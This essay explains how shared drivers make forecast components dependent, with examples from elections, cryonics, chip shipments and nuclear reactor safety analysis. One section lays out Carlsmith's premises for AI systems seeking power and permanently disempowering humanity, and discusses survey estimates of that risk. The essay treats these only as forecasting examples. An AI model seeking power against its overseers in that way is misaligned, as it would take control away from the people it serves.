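# Shared drivers in technology forecasts: what happens when linked components are treated as independent

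## What changes when the parts of a forecast depend on one another?

A technology forecast is an estimate of when a technology will arrive, what it will cost or how much it will be able to do. These are hard to estimate directly, so forecasters commonly split the forecast into components, estimate each one separately and combine the results. The simplest way to combine them treats the components as independent, but they often aren't, because a shared driver such as investment in the field, demand for its products or the general pace of engineering can move several of them at once. A forecast that leaves out a shared driver can be badly wrong even when each component estimate is sound.

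The size and direction of the error depend on how the components combine. In some forecasts, the components are steps that must all happen. A new kind of car battery reaches the road only if the cell survives enough charges, a factory can make it in volume, regulators accept it as safe and a carmaker builds a car around it. Other forecasts add components together, such as the costs of a data centre's building, chips and power connection, or the months each stage of a project takes. Others multiply quantities. For example, the computing power a chipmaker ships in a quarter is the number of chips times their average performance.

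Chip shipments and computing power per chip recently rose together at Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips for AI. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The average chip therefore became about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21). One quarter is thin evidence of a lasting link, but strong demand for AI is a plausible cause of both increases. Whether the two are linked matters for forecasts of the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

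### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The marginal probability of a step is its probability when nothing is assumed about the other steps. Its conditional probability is its probability given that stated other steps have happened. The joint probability is the probability that all the steps happen. Suppose a battery cell has a 60% chance of lasting long enough, and a factory for it has a 60% chance of opening on time. Both figures are marginal. If investors fund the factory more readily once the cell has proved itself, the chance of the factory opening on time given a good cell may be 80%. The cell then succeeds in 60% of possible futures, and the factory opens on time in 80% of those, so the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities would have given 36%.

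The general form of this calculation is the chain rule. For five steps, A to E, it reads:

P(all five) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C) × P(E given A, B, C and D)

The rule holds for any steps, taken in any order. Multiplying marginal probabilities is a special case that is correct when the components are independent, meaning that learning the outcomes of some does not change the probabilities of the others. Checking the components two at a time does not establish this. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the coins match. But the chance that all three happen is one in four, while the product of their marginal probabilities is one in eight.

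If five steps must all happen and each has a marginal probability of 60%, the joint probability under independence is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, or 7.8%. A second forecaster may accept all five marginals but think that each success makes the next one more likely, with probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The chain rule then gives 25.7%, more than three times as much, and the whole difference comes from how the steps depend on one another. Critics describe this kind of gap when they discuss the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of listing many necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities without fully conditioning on the earlier ones.

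### The limits on a joint probability

Two limits on the joint probability hold however the steps depend on one another. It cannot exceed the smallest marginal probability, here 60%, because all five steps happen only in futures where the least likely one happens. It can be as low as zero. Each step fails in 40% of futures, and if the failures overlap as little as possible, their total of 200% is more than enough to put at least one failure in every future. For n steps, the lower limit is the sum of the marginal probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Here, 3 − 4 = −1, so the lower limit is zero.

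When five steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed can be as high as 60% or as low as zero, depending on how the steps are linked. It is 60% if a single driver determines every outcome, so that the steps all succeed or all fail together. It is zero if a fixed budget allows exactly three of the five steps to succeed, even though each step still has a 60% chance when every choice of three is equally likely.

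The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten these limits without information about the dependence, according to Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a reference work on risk analysis for Sandia National Laboratories. The lower limit is seldom useful for long chains. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a study of AI agents that work in sequence, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average probability of the steps is below 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of steps. With five steps, the average has to be above 80% for the lower limit to be above zero.

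A range from 0 to 60% is too wide to act on, which partly explains the appeal of assuming independence, since that gives a single number. Ferson and colleagues put this habit first in their list of myths about dependence, arguing that a lack of evidence that components depend on each other does not justify assuming that they don't. Even partial knowledge can narrow the range. A forecaster may know only that the dependence is positive, meaning that the components tend to succeed or fail together. If success at the earlier steps never lowers the chance of success at the next one, every conditional probability in the chain rule is at least as high as the matching marginal probability, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 7.8%. Assuming independence gives this lower bound, so it produces a poor central estimate.

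### The direction of the error

Treating positively dependent events as independent makes the forecast probability too low when all of them must happen, and too high when one success is enough, as when five rival designs aim at the same goal. Five independent designs with a 60% chance each have about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of all failing, and so a 99% chance of at least one success. If one obstacle can stop all five, joint failure is more likely and the chance of at least one success is lower, falling to 60% if the designs always succeed or fail together.

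Dependence between parts matters in practice when one part is meant to back up another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 test missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. A second agent of this kind adds little protection, and an operator who multiplies the two failure rates will greatly overestimate it.

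People's unaided guesses can allow for dependence. *Independence Assumptions*, notes by Denain, Steinhardt and Shah from a forecasting course at Berkeley, describes an exercise in which students estimated the chance that Steinhardt would eat cereal the next morning and the chance that he would eat it at least once in the coming week. One answer was 40% for the single morning and 55% for the week, whereas seven independent mornings would give 97%. In four of the five pairs of answers, the weekly figure was lower than independence implies. These answers make sense if Steinhardt either likes cereal or does not, since that unknown fact would affect all seven mornings. The first explanation in the notes is that eating cereal today makes eating it tomorrow less likely, because he may run out or want a change. But that is negative dependence, which would push the weekly figure above 97%.

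Dependence between items does not change the average of their total, since the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but it can change the spread. If two cost items each come to $1 billion or $3 billion with equal chance, the average total is $4 billion in every case. But the worst total, $6 billion, occurs one time in four if the items are independent and one time in two if they always rise together. Smart (2014), writing as head of cost estimating at the US Missile Defense Agency, warned in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* that leaving correlation out of a cost analysis amounts to assuming independence and leads to a significant underestimate of total risk. According to *An Overview of Correlation* (2021), a budget needs more money to reach the same level of confidence when correlation is stronger, and the effect grows with the number of cost elements.

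Widening the uncertainty about each component does not correct the error of treating linked components as independent. Denain and colleagues simulate the 2016 US presidential election from state polls, with an independent polling error for each state, and Hillary Clinton wins more than 99% of the time. Her chance of winning stays above 99% when they give each state a distribution with fatter tails, because independent errors in fifty states largely cancel out even if some are large. An error in the same direction across many states would not cancel out this way.

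When a forecast multiplies linked quantities, treating them as independent can give the wrong mean as well as the wrong spread. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to depart from their averages in the same direction. Suppose that a chipmaker will ship 1 or 3 million chips, and that performance per chip will be 1 or 3 units, each with equal chance. The product of the means is 2 × 2 = 4. If the two always move together, total performance is 1 or 9, with a mean of 5. The difference of 1 is the covariance.

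Negative dependence reverses the direction in every case. Ferson and colleagues give trade-offs as a typical source of it, and chipmaking has an obvious one: a larger and more powerful chip takes up more of a silicon wafer, so a factory gets fewer chips out of each wafer. For the examples used so far, the results are:

| Combination | Components always move together | Independent components | Components pull against each other |
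|---|---|---|---|
| All of five steps at 60% happen | 60% | 7.8% | 0% |
| At least one of the five happens | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Two items of 1 or 3, added | 2 or 6, mean 4 | 2, 4 or 6, mean 4 | always 4 |
| Two quantities of 1 or 3, multiplied | 1 or 9, mean 5 | 1, 3 or 9, mean 4 | always 3 |

### What people mean by "correlation"

Strictly, a correlation is a number ρ between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. For two steps whose individual probabilities are known, ρ determines the probability that both succeed. If each has a 60% chance, a ρ of 0.2 raises the chance that both succeed from 36% to 40.8%. But five steps have 32 possible patterns of success and failure, and one number cannot describe the probabilities of them all. A ρ of zero also does not establish independence. If a quantity is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its own square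 is zero, even though the quantity determines the square.

Forecasters also use the word "dependence" more loosely, for situations that call for different remedies. One is a link between events in the world. For example, a good battery cell may attract the investors who fund the factory, or a boom in demand may fund both the cell and the factory. Safety engineers speak of common-cause failures when a fire, a flood or a shared manufacturing history disables several parts at once. Ferson and colleagues report that in practice such failures can often outweigh random breakdowns. Experiments can sometimes find the cause of a link. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent in their pairs with a different model, the link between the agents' failures weakened significantly. Choosing that model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

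A forecaster can also repeat one error across several components that don't affect each other. Nuclear safety analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that it arises when the same data are used to estimate several similar parts, and that ignoring it understates both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. For example, two pumps of the same make might share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Squaring the average of 2% gives a 0.04% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is the average of 0.01% and 0.09%, which is 0.05%. Choi adds that the effect on the overall result has been very small in many reactor studies, because a reactor's risk has many diverse contributors and because data from the plant itself reduce the number of shared estimates. A technology forecast whose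 five components all rest on one person's sense of how fast the field moves has neither safeguard.

The last usage concerns panels of experts, whose answers may move together: those who give a high probability to one step also give high probabilities to the rest. Suppose one expert puts each of the five steps at 90%, another puts each at 30%, and both treat the steps as independent. The average for every step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. But the first expert's joint probability is 59% and the second's is 0.2%, which average to about 30%. A forecaster who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should use the 30%, because the steps then share a driver, namely which expert's picture of the field is correct. If the experts differ only in how readily they give high probabilities, the gap between them is not evidence that the steps depend on one another, and a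 forecaster who estimates ρ from the panel's answers may be adding a link that does not exist.

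## Why do forecasters under-correct even when they condition on earlier steps?

The chain rule gives the right joint probability if the conditional probabilities are right, but these are hard to estimate. The forecaster has to imagine that the early steps have succeeded, then judge how far that success should change their view of the later ones. The best-known dispute over how badly people do this began with a forecast about an election.

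### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work on reasoning, lists the six stages he laid out: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which multiplies to about 1.6% over all six.

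By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. By 1 April his price on the betting exchange Betfair was 56%, down from about 70% the week before, according to Silver, quoted in Political Wire (2016). The same bettors saw a 63% chance that the party convention would need more than one ballot, and Silver thought the two prices didn't fit together well. If Trump won every convention that ended on the first ballot, those cases supplied 37 of his 56 points. The other 19 had to come from contested conventions, which meant bettors gave him roughly a 30% chance of winning one. But even with no chance in a contested convention, he would have stood at 37%, well above 25%.

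Trump's eventual win proves little by itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap after four stages is better evidence, because it concerns what Silver's numbers implied once the early stages had gone Trump's way. Silver was also slow to revise. Morris (2016), in *Fortune*, put Silver's estimate at only 12–13% in early January. In a postmortem that May, Silver wrote "We didn't just get unlucky" and admitted that his early odds had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He also suggested that he should have started at 10–12%, which the Princeton poll analyst Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. A total of 11% needs an average of about 69% per stage instead of 50%. Because the inputs were a pundit's guesses, the episode is a poor test of multiplying stages as such.

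### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, used Silver's Trump forecast to illustrate a general error. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates, rather than a candidate who had already been winning for months. In his view, knowing to condition on earlier steps does not prevent this error, because people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

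A simple model shows how much the probabilities should rise from stage to stage. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 saw a 10% chance that Trump's support was durable, giving him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that it was a fad, giving him a 45% chance at each. The marginal probability of passing any one stage is 49.5%, almost exactly Silver's figure. The conditional probabilities are 50%, 53%, 59%, 66%, 74% and 80%, because every success makes durable support more likely. Their product is 6%, about four times the product of the marginals. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 59%. A forecaster who starts at 50% must therefore assign 80% to the final stage, months before any of the earlier successes have happened.

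Yudkowsky also points to many people's reluctance to assign high conditional probabilities. He calculated that the market's 74% required roughly a 90% chance for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and noted that these figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone taught to avoid overconfidence. Even a mild reluctance has a large effect over many steps. If every step deserves 95% and the forecaster writes 85%, six steps give 38% instead of 74%, and twelve give 14% instead of 54%, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by listing more steps.

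Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that forecasters overlook alternative routes, so some of the steps they list are unnecessary. He thought this had mattered little in Silver's case, though Arbital gives an example from it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight expected in the sixth never took place.

A later critic of the method, about 75% sure of the case, argues that missed routes matter less than people suppose, because the final outcome usually requires most of the listed steps. The bigger problem, in the critic's view, is that forecasters bring the same habit of thought to several steps. Someone who expects technical change to come in jumps will give high probabilities wherever a jump would help, while someone who expects gradual change will give low ones throughout. When the second forecaster imagines an early step succeeding, they accept that step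 but still expect gradual change afterward, so they don't raise the later probabilities enough.

Success at an early step is also evidence about whose judgement to trust. In the earlier example, one of two equally credible experts gave every step a 90% chance and the other gave every step 30%. Once the first step succeeds, the optimist is three times as likely as the pessimist to be the one who understands the field, and the chance of the second step rises from 60% to 75%. A forecaster who shares the pessimist's outlook may accept this arithmetic but still not know what the optimist saw, so they have no specific belief about the field to revise.

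The same critic concedes that people often say the method's estimates are too low in practice, and that good evidence for this is lacking. One reader tried to supply some by guessing the chance of not underestimating each of six steps, from 90% for the first down to 50% for the last, and then used the disputed method itself, multiplying the six guesses to get 8%. The reader then made the same criticism of a multi-step forecast that puts the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

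The opposite fallacy makes a forecast too high. Someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds the probabilities up. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% if they are independent, and lower still if one obstacle can block them all. Forecasters seldom write down such a sum, and more often call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the reader to assume the total is high.

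### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's harshest example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had conditioned every estimate on the earlier steps going well. For example, he estimated the chance of the cryonics company going bankrupt assuming that society had not collapsed. He saw no route worth adding besides scanning and simulating the brain, because he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body below 0.1%. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

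Kaufman conceded two points. His first version had so many "other" categories that unspecified failures alone came to 75%, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to think as if one had really watched several unlikely things happen. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed how this difficulty could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of almost every later step. Kaufman had around thirty steps, and checking each against every such explanation would be daunting.

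Kaufman also defended the general method by citing the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a web shop, filling a basket and paying. He reports, without giving data, that multiplying the rates works fairly well there and beats guessing the overall rate. This is plausible because a shop measures its payment rate on customers who have already filled a basket, so the rate is conditioned on the earlier step. But nobody can measure how often a frozen patient who has survived two centuries of storage goes on to be scanned successfully. Routine technology forecasts, such as the share of drug candidates that pass each stage of trials, can also use measured conditional rates, whereas forecasts of a first-of-its-kind event cannot.

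### Why people overestimate joint probabilities in the laboratory

Psychologists have mostly found the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets on draws from bags of marbles. One was a single draw with a 50% chance of winning. The other required drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Most people preferred the second bet.

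In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students sampled marbles from five boxes to learn what share of each box was solid-coloured. They then estimated the chance of single draws and of pairs of draws from two boxes. Their estimates for pairs were too high by 18 percentage points on average. With twice the experience, the estimates correlated better with the true values (0.62, up from 0.41) but were still 17 points too high. In about half the cases, students rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. The draws were independent, so a link between the boxes cannot explain the overestimates.

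People's probability estimates for one-off events are similarly incoherent. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated the probabilities of two such events and of both happening, and the three answers contradicted one another on 56% of trials. Contradictions were more common when the joint question came first (62%) than when it came last (51%), which modestly supports estimating each event's probability before the joint probability.

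The laboratory result and the multiple-stage fallacy can both be real because people combine the probabilities differently in each case. Nilsson and colleagues found that most of their students seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities, leaning towards the lower one. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower figure, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56%, whereas the correct answer is 40%. Forecasters who write out their steps avoid this error by multiplying the probabilities. Their inputs can still be wrong, and reluctance to go near 100% makes them too low.

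*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes a single mechanism for several such biases, in which people judge probabilities by recalling instances and sometimes misread one. These errors pull estimates towards 50%. If people misread one instance in ten, their average estimate is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. Suppose six independent steps each have a true probability of 80%, which gives a joint probability of 26%. People asked for the joint probability directly would overestimate it, answering 31% on average. If they were asked about each step instead, they would say 74% on average, and multiplying those estimates would give 16%, an underestimate. However, Nilsson and colleagues found that students whose answers were more erratic did not break the rule more often, which is a difficulty for this account.

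### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
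| 1. Building capable AI systems that plan and understand power becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with very damaging results | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
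| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and listed ways it might affect his own estimate. He might not have fully imagined the earlier premises being true, and so treated the premises as less correlated than they are. Adding premises might have lowered the total, and the conclusion could be true even if a premise failed, so he called his figure a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and then restated it to ask whether things would go well. He also warned that using only one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen.

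In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He does not appear to have published which probabilities he changed, but small changes would have been enough. Setting the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%, and no change is larger than 12 points. A forecaster who conditioned a little too weakly at every step could easily be off by a factor of two.

About ten reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises, and the critic who blamed shared habits of thought found that most of the correlations between premises were positive. Reviewers who thought safe systems would be hard to build (premise 3) also tended to expect power-seeking to grow out of control (premise 5), and those who saw strong incentives to build the systems (premise 2) tended to expect reckless deployment (premise 4).

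This evidence is very weak, as the critic said at the time. The critic left out one reviewer and had to fill in missing values for another. The correlations are also not independent evidence, because one reviewer who is pessimistic about everything raises all of them. Even a larger sample would show only that reviewers' opinions are correlated, which could reflect their temperaments as much as any link between the events.

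### Froolow's resampled survey

The sharpest dispute about independence in this setting concerns *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow's entry in an essay contest on AI risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He adapted Carlsmith's premises, dropping the 2070 deadline and asking about catastrophe given that advanced AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while respondents who estimated the total directly gave 23.2% on average. The gap is small, but it is in the direction expected from the laboratory work.

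Froolow objected to multiplying averages at all. He borrowed a method Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to estimate the number of alien civilisations. His simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers together and repeats the process 5,000 times. High answers cannot offset a low one, because a single answer of 10% keeps the product at or below 10% however high the other five are. More than half of the simulated products were below 3%, and Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

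The procedure combines one person's view of step 3 with another's view of step 5, which makes sense only if uncertainty about one step is unrelated to uncertainty about the other. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 20% or 80%, and a forecaster finds the two values equally likely. If the uncertainties are independent, the product is 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%, with a mean of 25%. If the probabilities are always both high or both low, the product is 4% or 64%, with a mean of 34%. The extra 9 points are the covariance of the two estimates (0.3 × 0.3). The effect is much larger over six steps, where the mean is 1.6% if the estimates vary independently and 13% if they rise and fall together.

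A commenter on the essay illustrated the objection with two respondents, one who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Averaging the two respondents' overall estimates gives about a 47% chance of catastrophe. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters combine low probabilities on some steps with high probabilities on others.

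Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method and checked the correlations between the survey answers. He found more than chance would produce, most of them involving the step about how hard it is to build safe systems, and more positive than negative. He judged them too weak to overturn the result, partly because merging some of the steps had left the overall pattern intact. Another commenter then suggested a more direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed ones:

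| Average | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Froolow concluded that ignoring correlation might be lowering his result by about half, which he considered tolerable when the answers were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is fair for the 1.6% estimate, which rises only to 2.3% when correlation is included. But the independence assumption lowers the ordinary mean of the risk by nearly 8 percentage points.

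The choice of average affects the result even more than the independence assumption does. A geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms and converts back, which gives very low answers a lot of weight. It has done well in tests that pool several people's forecasts of the same event. But Froolow describes the simulated products as possible worlds, and the overall chance of an event is the ordinary mean of its chances in those worlds. If a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of landing heads, the chance of heads is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

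A few people gave the very low answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had varied the numbers within a single chain of steps, and he expected a network of linked questions, which a project called MTAIR was then building, to handle the structure better.

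## How does a common-cause factor work?

Forecasters who list steps tend to raise the probabilities of later steps too little when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. With a common-cause factor, they no longer have to make most of these adjustments. The forecaster names the shared driver, assigns a probability to each of its values, and estimates every step's probability at each value. For each value, the forecaster treats the steps as independent and multiplies their probabilities. The joint probability is the average of these products, weighted by the probability of each value.

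The five steps in the earlier example, each with a marginal probability of 60%, might share a driver such as investment in the field, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each step has an 80% chance if investment is strong and 40% if it is weak, which keeps the marginal probability at 60%, and the steps are independent once the level of investment is known. All five succeed in 32.8% of the strong futures (0.8⁵) and 1.0% of the weak ones (0.4⁵). The average is 16.9%, more than twice the 7.8% that independence gives. For someone who doesn't know the level of investment, success on the first step raises the chance that investment is strong from 50% to 67%, which raises the chance of the second step from 60% to 67%.

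### The one-factor formula

In the usual version, the driver, z, has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z = 1 means conditions are better than in 84% of possible futures. Each step has a hidden score, √ρ z + √(1−ρ) ε, where ε is luck specific to that step. It has the same distribution as z and is unrelated to the luck of the other steps. The number ρ is both the share of the score's variance that comes from the driver and the correlation between the scores of any two steps.

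A step succeeds if its score exceeds −a, with a = Φ⁻¹(p). Here p is the step's marginal probability, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For p = 60%, a is 0.253. Once z is fixed, only the private luck is uncertain, and step i succeeds with probability Φ((a_i + √ρ z)/√(1−ρ)). Multiplying over the steps and averaging over z gives the formula:

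P(all) = ∫ φ(z) × ∏ Φ((a_i + √ρ z)/√(1−ρ)) dz

The symbol ∏ stands for the product over all the steps, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, which gives likely values of the driver more weight. For five steps at 60%, numerical integration gives these results:

| ρ | Chance of each step, poor conditions (z = −1) | Average conditions (z = 0) | Good conditions (z = 1) | Chance that all five succeed |
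|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 61% | 78% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 64% | 91% | 25.3% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 71% | 99% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A forecaster can use the middle columns to choose ρ without thinking about correlations. They estimate how likely a step would be in a good decade for the field and in a poor one, then find the row that matches.

At ρ = 0.5, the probabilities of the five steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, are 60%, 73%, 80%, 84% and 86%. These are close to the probabilities that gave 25.7% in the earlier chain-rule example.

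ρ is the correlation between the steps' hidden scores, not between their successes and failures. When ρ is 0.5 and each step has a 60% chance of success, the correlation between two steps' yes-or-no outcomes is only about 0.33. A forecaster who measured 0.33 in a record of past projects and entered it as ρ would calculate a 19% chance that all five steps succeed, when the correct figure is 25%.

### How nuclear engineers met the problem

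Reactor designers rely on redundancy. If one pump fails one time in a thousand, two pumps should fail together one time in a million, provided that no single cause can stop both. That condition did not hold at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, when a fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant's builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire and the other four failed five and a half hours later, but the staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

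Seven months later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full estimate of the chance of a reactor accident, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its team devoted much of an appendix to what they called common mode failures. They argued that every component's failure probability is partly independent and partly due to shared causes. They had little data on how to split it, so they set a lower and an upper bound and took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

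The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of three neighbouring control rods, which stop a reactor when they drop into the core. One rod fails to insert with probability 10⁻⁴. The lower bound treats the rods as independent, which gives 10⁻¹² for all three. The upper bound supposes that one failure in a hundred also causes the other two rods to fail, which gives 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of these bounds is 10⁻⁹, whereas the arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", arguing that the lower bound was absurdly low and that there was no evidence the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. Froolow's estimate of AI risk depended on the choice of average in the same way.

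The reviewers' only evidence on the system that inserts the rods came from a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, where operators found the whole system inoperable. One such case in 659 reactor-years implied a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ that the system would fail each time it was needed, four to five times the 1975 figure.

Lewis and colleagues also criticised the 1975 team's analysis of Browns Ferry. The last four valves failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out, but the team had treated their failure time as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Once someone had identified the tank, little about the timing was still random. The review concluded that the method was sound, that the study's treatment of common-cause failure was inadequate, and that the true uncertainty in the chance of a core melt was greater than the factor of five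 the study claimed. It could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because the study had also given operators too little credit for improvising.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed about the size of the problem. It replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the 1975 results were probably pessimistic and, at worst, optimistic by a factor of less than four. The NRC meanwhile disavowed the 1975 study's executive summary. According to the agency's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a major reactor accident then kept the study from becoming irrelevant.

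### Fleming's beta factor

In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed a simpler treatment of the shared part. Suppose each of two identical components fails with probability q. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable both components at once, and the remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect one component alone. Then:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1−β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the independent term is 0.00000081. The two components fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, roughly 100 times as often as the one in a million that independence implies. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, likewise found that shared causes make redundant equipment orders of magnitude more likely to fail than chance alone would. Adding a third component hardly helps, because the shared term is still one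 in 10,000, whereas under independence all three would fail together once in a billion occasions.

The beta factor is a common-cause factor whose driver has two settings. Usually the components fail or survive independently, but occasionally a shock disables them all. The normally distributed driver in the one-factor formula has a range of settings, each of which shifts the odds without deciding the outcome. Manufacturers use similar factors to model defects that cluster on silicon wafers, and researchers use them to model AI systems whose scores on many benchmarks rise together.

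The beta factor is attractive because it needs only one extra number. Stott, Britton and colleagues explain in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that its successors need more. If a three-component system fails when any two components fail, a shock that hits only two matters as much as one that hits all three, and β alone does not distinguish the two cases. The system's failure probability is approximately 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃, where Q₁ is the chance that a given component fails by itself, Q₂ the chance that a shared cause disables a given pair, and Q₃ the chance that a shared cause disables all three. Analysts therefore replaced β with the alpha factors, a set of fractions that give the share of failure events involving one component, two components and so on.

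Those fractions come from pooled records of breakdowns at nuclear plants, and estimating them requires several judgements. Analysts must decide, for example, whether two failures a few days apart had one cause. The records also don't include how often plants called on each component, so analysts must infer that from testing schedules. Stott and colleagues, who work on rockets, show that the estimate depends on whether analysts assume plants test their components together or in turn, and they warn against applying the nuclear figures to spacecraft without examining them first.

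### Predicted and actual core damage

The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. Later assessments mostly fall between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, according to the book chapter *General Conclusions*. The chapter also counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years up to Fukushima, or about one in 1,300, which is roughly 10 to 100 times the assessed rates. Rose and Sweeting, who also wrote after Fukushima, estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which implies about four over the same 14,400 reactor-years.

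Most of the disagreement is about what to count. The NRC counts an accident as core damage only if it severely damages enough of the core to threaten public health if the contents escaped, so melting a few fuel elements does not qualify. Including military reactors brings the total since the early 1950s to about 20, though nobody made the civilian predictions with those reactors in mind. Rose and Sweeting relied on lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency had not published its own.

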